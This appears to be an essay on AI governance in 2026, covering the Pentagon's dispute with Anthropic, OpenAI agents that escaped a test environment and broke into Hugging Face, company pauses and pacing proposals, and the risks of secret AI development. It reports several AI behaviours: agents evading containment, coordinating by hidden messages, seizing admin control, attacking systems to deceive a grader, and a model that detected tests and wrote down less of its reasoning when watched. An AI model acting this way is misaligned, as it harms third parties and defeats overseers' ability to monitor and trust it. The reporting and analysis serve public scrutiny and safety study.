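Voters elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026. The new members take their seats in January, so the outgoing Congress has the first chance to set the Genesis Mission's budget for next year. A stopgap law keeps the Energy Department at its 2026 funding until 11 December. If Congress passes another short extension, the new members will make the decision.

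They will also be in office when Clayton's recommendations arrive. Their committees can demand to see the unpublished framework and can call company heads to explain their audits. Most members of Congress had no chance to scrutinise the bomb programme in this way.

A law that required licences, or took half of the companies' shares, would be much harder to pass. Trump could veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Neither party has held that many seats in both since the 1960s, so the law would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

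## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The armed forces can buy frontier AI from the companies that make it without a new law, but a company can attach conditions to the sale. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes, and the Trump administration responded by trying to shut the company out of all government work.

### The January strategy

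On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In his strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he told commanders to redesign how they plan and fight as if today's AI had always existed. He referred to an "AI arms race" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using models that sometimes behave in ways nobody intended.

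Hegseth launched seven projects. In one, AI agents would help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Further projects are in a classified annex.

The strategy makes three main demands of suppliers:

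- The department will favour companies whose newest models it can put into service within 30 days of their public release.
- Suppliers must build systems from parts that another firm can replace without the original contractor's help.
- Every AI contract must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026.

Hegseth also wanted competition instead of central planning, and intended to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars companies were already investing. Groves did nearly the reverse. Under Hegseth's approach, the military would own no frontier project, but it would keep its suppliers interchangeable. It could then switch easily between them and would have little reason to accept any one supplier's conditions.

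### The two refused uses

Both sides accept most of the facts set out in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic later supplied a special version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

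That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

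On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and everyone affiliated with the department, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Two days later Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

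At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Treasury, the State Department and others began removing Claude within days. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

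Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the four-page memo behind the designation. In it, he called the company a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. The DX rating that the congressional commission wanted for AI uses this power. The president can also allocate scarce materials and services, pay companies to expand production, and collect information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make AI companies report their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump cancelled in 2025.

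The Act falls well short of nationalisation, since a company keeps its property and its other customers. An early version also let the government seize property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

An order that put the Pentagon first in the queue for Claude would be fairly ordinary. Hegseth wanted different contract terms, and it is more doubtful that an order could impose them. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The Pentagon could reply that it wanted a product Anthropic already sold, with two restrictions deleted from the contract.

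That reply would be weaker if Claude had learned in training to refuse some military tasks. Anthropic would then have to train a different model, and it could object that the Act doesn't let the government order a product that a company has chosen not to make. It might add that forcing its engineers to change what Claude will say violates their freedom of speech. The government could point to General Motors, which had never sold ventilators when Trump ordered it to make them in 2020, though the company was already preparing to make them. No court has ruled on how much power the Act gives the government over AI models, and the department never used it against Anthropic.

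The threat still mattered in court. Lin noted that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and that the threat came days before Hegseth labelled the company a danger to it. A government that suspected sabotage would hardly want to force the suspect to keep supplying it, though it could reasonably worry about depending on a supplier it can't control.

### Two courts, two answers

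Anthropic sued on 9 March. Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to bring two cases, one before Lin in California and one before a federal appeals court in Washington. The account of the appeals ruling below follows *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
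| **Ruling** | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |
| **What the law covers** | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that a person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| **Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?** | It cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has it | It trains the model and could in theory send out updates |
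| **Was this punishment for speaking out?** | Yes, which made it unconstitutional | No, the department was reacting to the failure of contract talks |

The different wording of the laws could explain why the courts reached different results on manipulation, but not why they disagreed about punishment, since both judged the same events. Lin's view has strong support in Michael's memo, where he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court's view also has support, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government contracts, and the administration acted only when the talks failed.

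Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, appeals judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried that Claude was unpredictable, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

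Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

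Until it does, the second designation stands. Some contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two that, according to Lin's order, led the talks to break down.

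### Who should decide

The department's best argument, which supporters of nationalisation also use, is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Commanders also need to know that a tool will be available when they need it. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms, though a commander who had to call for an exception might regard that as a role in operations.

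Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic can answer that it never claimed the right to command anyone. Every manufacturer knows some limits of its product better than the buyer does, and a firm that won't sell for one purpose leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. Anthropic's argument about surveillance is harder to defend on these grounds, because it rests on a judgment about what the law should be. But until Congress updates the law, "any lawful use" lets officials exploit whatever the old law's drafters failed to foresee.

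These positions are closer than the public quarrel suggests. Amodei offered to leave, and Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier it likes. The principle that elected authorities decide how to fight is a good reason to end a contract but a poor one to stop an aircraft maker's payroll office from using Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also warns that the label might apply to a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection, if the mere ability to manipulate a product is enough.

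The restrictions were also weaker than either side implied. Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude Gov to do, so if an agency had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned about it from news reports. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its terms either.

### What the other suppliers did

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. OpenAI had won a contract in June 2025, and Google and xAI in July, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Google, which had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons early in 2025, supplied the first model on GenAI.mil. Hegseth announced at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, that xAI's Grok would run on classified and unclassified networks. Annett and Giordano discuss this plan in *Artificial Intelligence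 and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. SpaceX, already a large military contractor, bought xAI in February 2026.

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, a day after the deadline. The agreement prohibited mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, considers the first two limits essentially the same as Anthropic's and concludes that the department objected to the company rather than to its restrictions.

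He may be right, but contracts with similar wording can mean different things. A ban on surveillance that is already illegal adds no new limits on the department, and Anthropic wanted protection against surveillance that the law allows. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the work to a competitor.

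Anthropic's refusal carried less weight because the Pentagon had several AI suppliers. The company could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but not other companies' models. Still, the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace quickly. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had failed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Grogan writes that a targeting system that included Claude suggested and ranked targets in the opening phase, when American forces struck about 1,000 targets in a day. The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

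The government's leverage was also limited because Anthropic had many other customers. On Grogan's figures, its contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of its annualized revenue of $9 billion by the end of 2025. Losing the contract was therefore not much of a threat, whereas a start-up that sold mainly to the armed forces would have found it much harder to refuse. The ban on contractors was far more serious, and Anthropic warned that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing in November, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports.

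Competition between AI companies made it easier for the military to drop Anthropic, which could more easily give up military contracts because it had a large civilian market. A single government project would have no independent owner who could refuse an order and go to court. Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, whereas employees of OpenAI and Google publicly filed a brief in support of their competitor in March 2026.

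### Separate military and commercial tracks

Grogan expects disputes like this to end in a permanent split between military and commercial AI development. In his view, the most capable systems will be developed out of public view and trained on intercepted messages, satellite images and records of operations that no company can obtain. He thinks the government will often start with open-weight models, such as the two OpenAI released in August 2025, because it can retrain them on classified data without asking the maker. He sees another route in SpaceX's purchase of xAI, where a defence contractor buys a frontier developer.

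Claude Gov already has different safeguards and looser terms than the commercial Claude, and the Pentagon tests each version itself. Some projects appear only in the classified annex. If a model turned out to be unusually good or bad at choosing targets, the public would probably not hear about it.

Much less evidence supports the idea that the hidden systems are, or soon will be, the most capable. Hegseth demanded new commercial models within 30 days of release, which would be an odd priority if the department had better ones of its own. He also said the department could not rely on models that were months or years old, which is a reason not to depend on open-weight models from 2025. When Anthropic revealed Mythos in April, officials discussed working with the company they had just banned. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

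Grogan also thinks commercial AI companies can't meet the security requirements of classified work without years of reorganisation. But the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. His other main premise is that huge training runs no longer matter much, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for under $6 million. That figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research and the cost of buying the chips, and American companies have since spent more on computing. A frontier project would therefore still be hard to keep secret.

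Some of the evidence Grogan needs would be classified if it existed, so outsiders can't rule out his claim. The public evidence looks more like the arrangement Tabarrok predicted in 2024, in which the military buys general models and keeps its own additions secret. Military and commercial AI already differ in their data, rules and uses, but they still run largely on the same models. Outsiders can therefore get a rough idea of what military AI can do by testing the commercial versions, but they have very little way of finding out what the armed forces use it for.

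## Rival companies under public scrutiny in 2026

Outsiders know much more about what went wrong inside AI companies in 2026 than about how armed forces use those companies' models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This episode is the best test of how scrutiny affects competing companies.

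### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to go public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from beginning to end. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

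On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably to blame. It announced this the next day and said its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). But its technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen warning signs much earlier. The table combines that report with the other disclosures.

| Date | Who found out | What they learned | How |
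|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules | The team saw it happen |
| 27 June | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents in a cyber test were misusing an internal system | A monitoring alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of that system | An alert after the system failed |
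| 16 July | The public | An unknown AI system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's | The companies compared evidence |
| 21 July | The public | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI announced it |
| 30 July | The public | Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests | Anthropic announced it |
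| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May | OpenAI's technical report |

Eight weeks passed between the first observation and OpenAI's public admission. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and fixed several weaknesses, but restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders who handle incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. By this account, for which OpenAI is the only source, some employees had important information that never reached the people who could have acted on it.

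### What outsiders could find out

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company depends on people sharing models openly, so he might have said this anyway, but the sequence of events supports him. OpenAI confirmed the connection only when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

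However, victims can expose only the failures that affect them. When agents took over one of OpenAI's internal systems in late June, no outside company was harmed, and the public heard nothing about it for weeks.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, then investigated at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment from the company, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

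The independent investigators disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. Its August report repeats this explanation but also mentions attempts to deceive the software that marked the answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explains that the investigators found the agents could already produce an answer to any task. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could convince it they had earned their answers honestly. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' motive matters for safety because guarding answers better could stop theft but would do little about agents that try to deceive whoever checks their work.

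Wijk and colleagues investigated only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Forlini gives an even shorter one, starting on 7 July. Either way, the investigation excluded the warnings in May and what OpenAI did after the attack. No independent investigator has publicly explained why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. METR had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas American air-crash investigators have a legal right to the evidence they need.

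In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's cases went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, but the company disclosed them only on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. It may have found them only because the news led it to check its old tests, which would also be a benefit of scrutiny. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

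In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. AI agents also got into Australian government websites, according to a Euronews report cited in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and its Chinese edition. Australian officials learned of this only after a delay.

Journalists could identify missing information in the companies' accounts but had no way to compel its release. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. When she asked OpenAI about the instructions, it did not reply.

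Congress and regulators can demand documents, but they showed less urgency. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that when Altman visited Congress in late July, a reporter asked him whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings, and he said "not really". Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Later that month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

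### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

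The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The public list at launch had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

Unlike Szilard with his petition in 1945, the employees who signed the open letter had the support of the organisations they worked for. Altman called the letter "very important" and said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter is therefore weak evidence of dissent, but it does show that people at rival companies agreed they had a common problem.

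In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Timothy Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, broke the letter's case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously dangerous, and creating a way to slow it down is a good response. They were uncertain about the case but thought it strong enough to justify preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The government could make these preparations without first deciding that companies should slow down.

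### The pauses

OpenAI did slow down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack, and of models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around an internet restriction on 20 September. It reported this incident within five days, compared with eight weeks for the first warning signs in the Hugging Face case. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

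These pauses are the best evidence that scrutiny worked, but OpenAI might have made some of these changes without it. It stopped the tests involved in the attack on 20 July, before it had publicly admitted anything. It also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because businesses won't want agents that might attack other people's computers.

Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI released the original GPT-6 Astra even though testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. The testers had found that the model could recognize about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it recognized that someone was reading it.

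There is no secret project to compare these companies with. If a government laboratory had a similar accident in 2026 and hid it, outsiders would not know whether it had stopped its tests on the first day or continued for months. A secret project might even respond faster, because its staff could report an accident without worrying about customers or newspapers. The events of 2026 therefore show how scrutiny helped some companies find and correct mistakes, but not how much safer they were than a secret project would have been.

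### A lead worth seven weeks

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead among the most capable models between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a company that delayed a model for two months could expect to lose its place. These figures show how close the race was, but not whether any company cut precautions to stay in it.

The companies' own rules are more direct evidence. Rodriguez says that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Leads last about seven weeks, so this condition could exempt Anthropic from pausing most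 of the time.

Both policy changes fit the 2013 race model, but companies sometimes behave better than their policies require. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

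Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check that the delay happened. Anthropic had mentioned the delay a month earlier as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which makes it more believable because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. Stock market rules made Anthropic reveal something about its research schedule, though they exist to protect shareholders, not the public.

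The delay also set Anthropic back less than it seemed. The company continued smaller research projects, and it had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before the listing. UA.News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Asking for common limits

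Amodei made his first public case for slowing down on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also admitted that Anthropic had experienced similar but less serious incidents.

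His plan had three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with badges, company computers and about the same access as internal risk teams. The evaluators can publish their findings, and the company can remove sensitive information but not criticism.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The US government would need to exempt them from antitrust law.
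3. Democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps for a limit on AI that improves itself.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In the second essay, Amodei describes how such matching can start. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies often become interested in the same practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some recruits say what Anthropic wants to hear. The approach works only for practices that outsiders can see.

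Infobae notes that the first step lets others watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that watching could still make a slowdown easier to sustain, because companies could not race in secret for long. But according to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make rules for frontier companies compulsory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles:

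- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a dangerous release, training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have evaluators working inside it.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
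- Regulators could stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved enough. Amodei leaves it to an expert agency to set those levels.

The waiting period would matter more as research speeds up. Suppose a company needs each new model to help build the next, and building one takes six months. A 90-day wait would lengthen that cycle by half, to about nine months. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would make the cycle about four times as long.

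Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Tech Trenches complains that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. The distinction can be hard to draw even for an honest company, because a model that finds errors in training software could make the next model both safer and more capable.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo proposing a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had protections suited to one level of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

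OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower number means better predictions. Pachocki admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. It might also miss much of the progress from reinforcement learning, so a company might stay within the limit while its agents became much more capable.

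The larger difference between the two proposals is enforcement. Amodei wants regulators who could block a training run, whereas the OpenAI memo doesn't say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. According to Outlook Business, Pachocki had written in September that he expected and hoped for more voluntary slowdowns until companies shared safety standards. The White House accord later that month produced voluntary controls but no common limit on speed.

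Rival companies may not be free to agree on a limit themselves. Lawfare warns that a joint pause might violate antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a pause would be legal. A law imposing the same limit on every company would avoid this problem and also bind companies that had refused to join a voluntary agreement.

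### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written in its own interest, for example to keep out competitors. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger they warned about. That doesn't fully answer Sacks, because sincere people can also ask for rules that benefit them.

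It is more useful to ask which companies the rules would burden. Fortune (2026) reported that when Sacks attacked Anthropic again in August 2026, Amodei answered that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. The waiting period supports his claim. It would apply when a company built a model much more capable than earlier ones, so it would tend to slow the leader and give others time to catch up, which a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to want.

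But the law would also cover companies close to the frontier, and Amodei doesn't say exactly what counts as close. A challenger might face expensive audits and tests that today's leaders didn't face while they were growing. Slower development could also save the leaders money, since each new model costs more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, but he has a financial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips for those models.

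Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the regulator is the weak point. He complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Anthropic has good reason to take this seriously, because the administration that labelled it a supply chain risk might also appoint the people who decide whether it can train a model. Courts could review those decisions, but a company could lose its lead while waiting for a ruling.

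The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, doubts that "capture" is the right word. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and much of the public distrusts the industry. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to change the bill's language on federal rules overriding state laws. Public attention had made Anthropic give ground, as Tabarrok would expect, but until then the company had been doing the kind of private lobbying that worries Sacks.

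## Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies can develop models as privately as they lobby. A company can keep a model secret without classifying it, by using it internally and not announcing it. The public first heard of Claude Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune found draft announcements that Anthropic had left unsecured. Outsiders learned of three more unreleased Anthropic models only because METR was working inside the company. People disagree about whether private development should be secret.

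### Releasing in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the full version in case people misused it. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this caution to the company's view at the time that AGI would arrive in a single jump. If so, developers could only practise for it, by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI later saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching what people do with the current one.

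OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, argued for releasing each model in turn. A gradual transition would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes would still do fairly little harm. It would also help developers avoid having only one chance to get things right.

This is a good argument as long as the released models are close to the company's best. If they aren't, society is adapting to an older system. The argument also works best for closed models, which a company can correct or withdraw, whereas nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Releasing models also brought OpenAI customers and investors, so it had other reasons to like the policy.

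OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability". But a company with this view may still decide that some abilities are too dangerous to sell to everyone, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

### Too few people to notice a mistake

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, made the best-known case against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he expects a company that has it to wait longer. He thinks its leaders would fear that an announcement would cause a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead the government to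 shut the project down. Meanwhile, he expects them to use the system to build stronger ones.

A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. An even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. The smaller group might also have to choose whether the AI should ever lie, or whom it should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Someone might propose retraining the AI so that people could follow its reasoning, which would take a lot of time and make it perform much worse. Kokotajlo worries most about faults that lead an AI to stop its developers from noticing them. If the AI were more capable than its developers and had wide access to their computers, a single fault of this kind could cause a catastrophe.

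If the AI worked as intended, the same few people could use it to take over the government, or for smaller ends, such as avoiding a trial for risks they had taken earlier. Kokotajlo expects them to tell the president, because a president who knows the secret is likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor. This part of his argument is speculative, but he identifies a real weakness in relying on the White House to oversee a secret project.

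Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought news of progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes they are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects China to find out through spying, whatever the American public is told, just as Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. The spying argument is more convincing for China than for other American companies, which presumably spy on each other much less. News that a method works, even without details, can save a competitor months of trying others.

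His compromise would keep model weights secret but make much else public:

- Once a model reached a set score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish its argument that the work was safe, invite comments, and let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission.

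Kokotajlo thinks this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand researchers would be 250 times as many as a team of 40, although most would have less time and know the system less well. The same executives would still make the decisions, but more people could tell them they were wrong.

### What to be open about

Eight years earlier Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, had explained why a developer might share some things and not others.

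| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Ideas spread, and a small group finds it harder to monopolise AI | Rivals catch up, so the leader can't afford to pause |
| Safety methods | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can find errors | Very little, unless they reveal other secrets |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
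| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the developer | Very little |

Bostrom worried mainly that sharing science and code would make the race closer. Suppose a developer needs another six months to make a finished AI controllable. If competitors have the same algorithms, one of them may go ahead without doing that work. A safe AI might also run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that.

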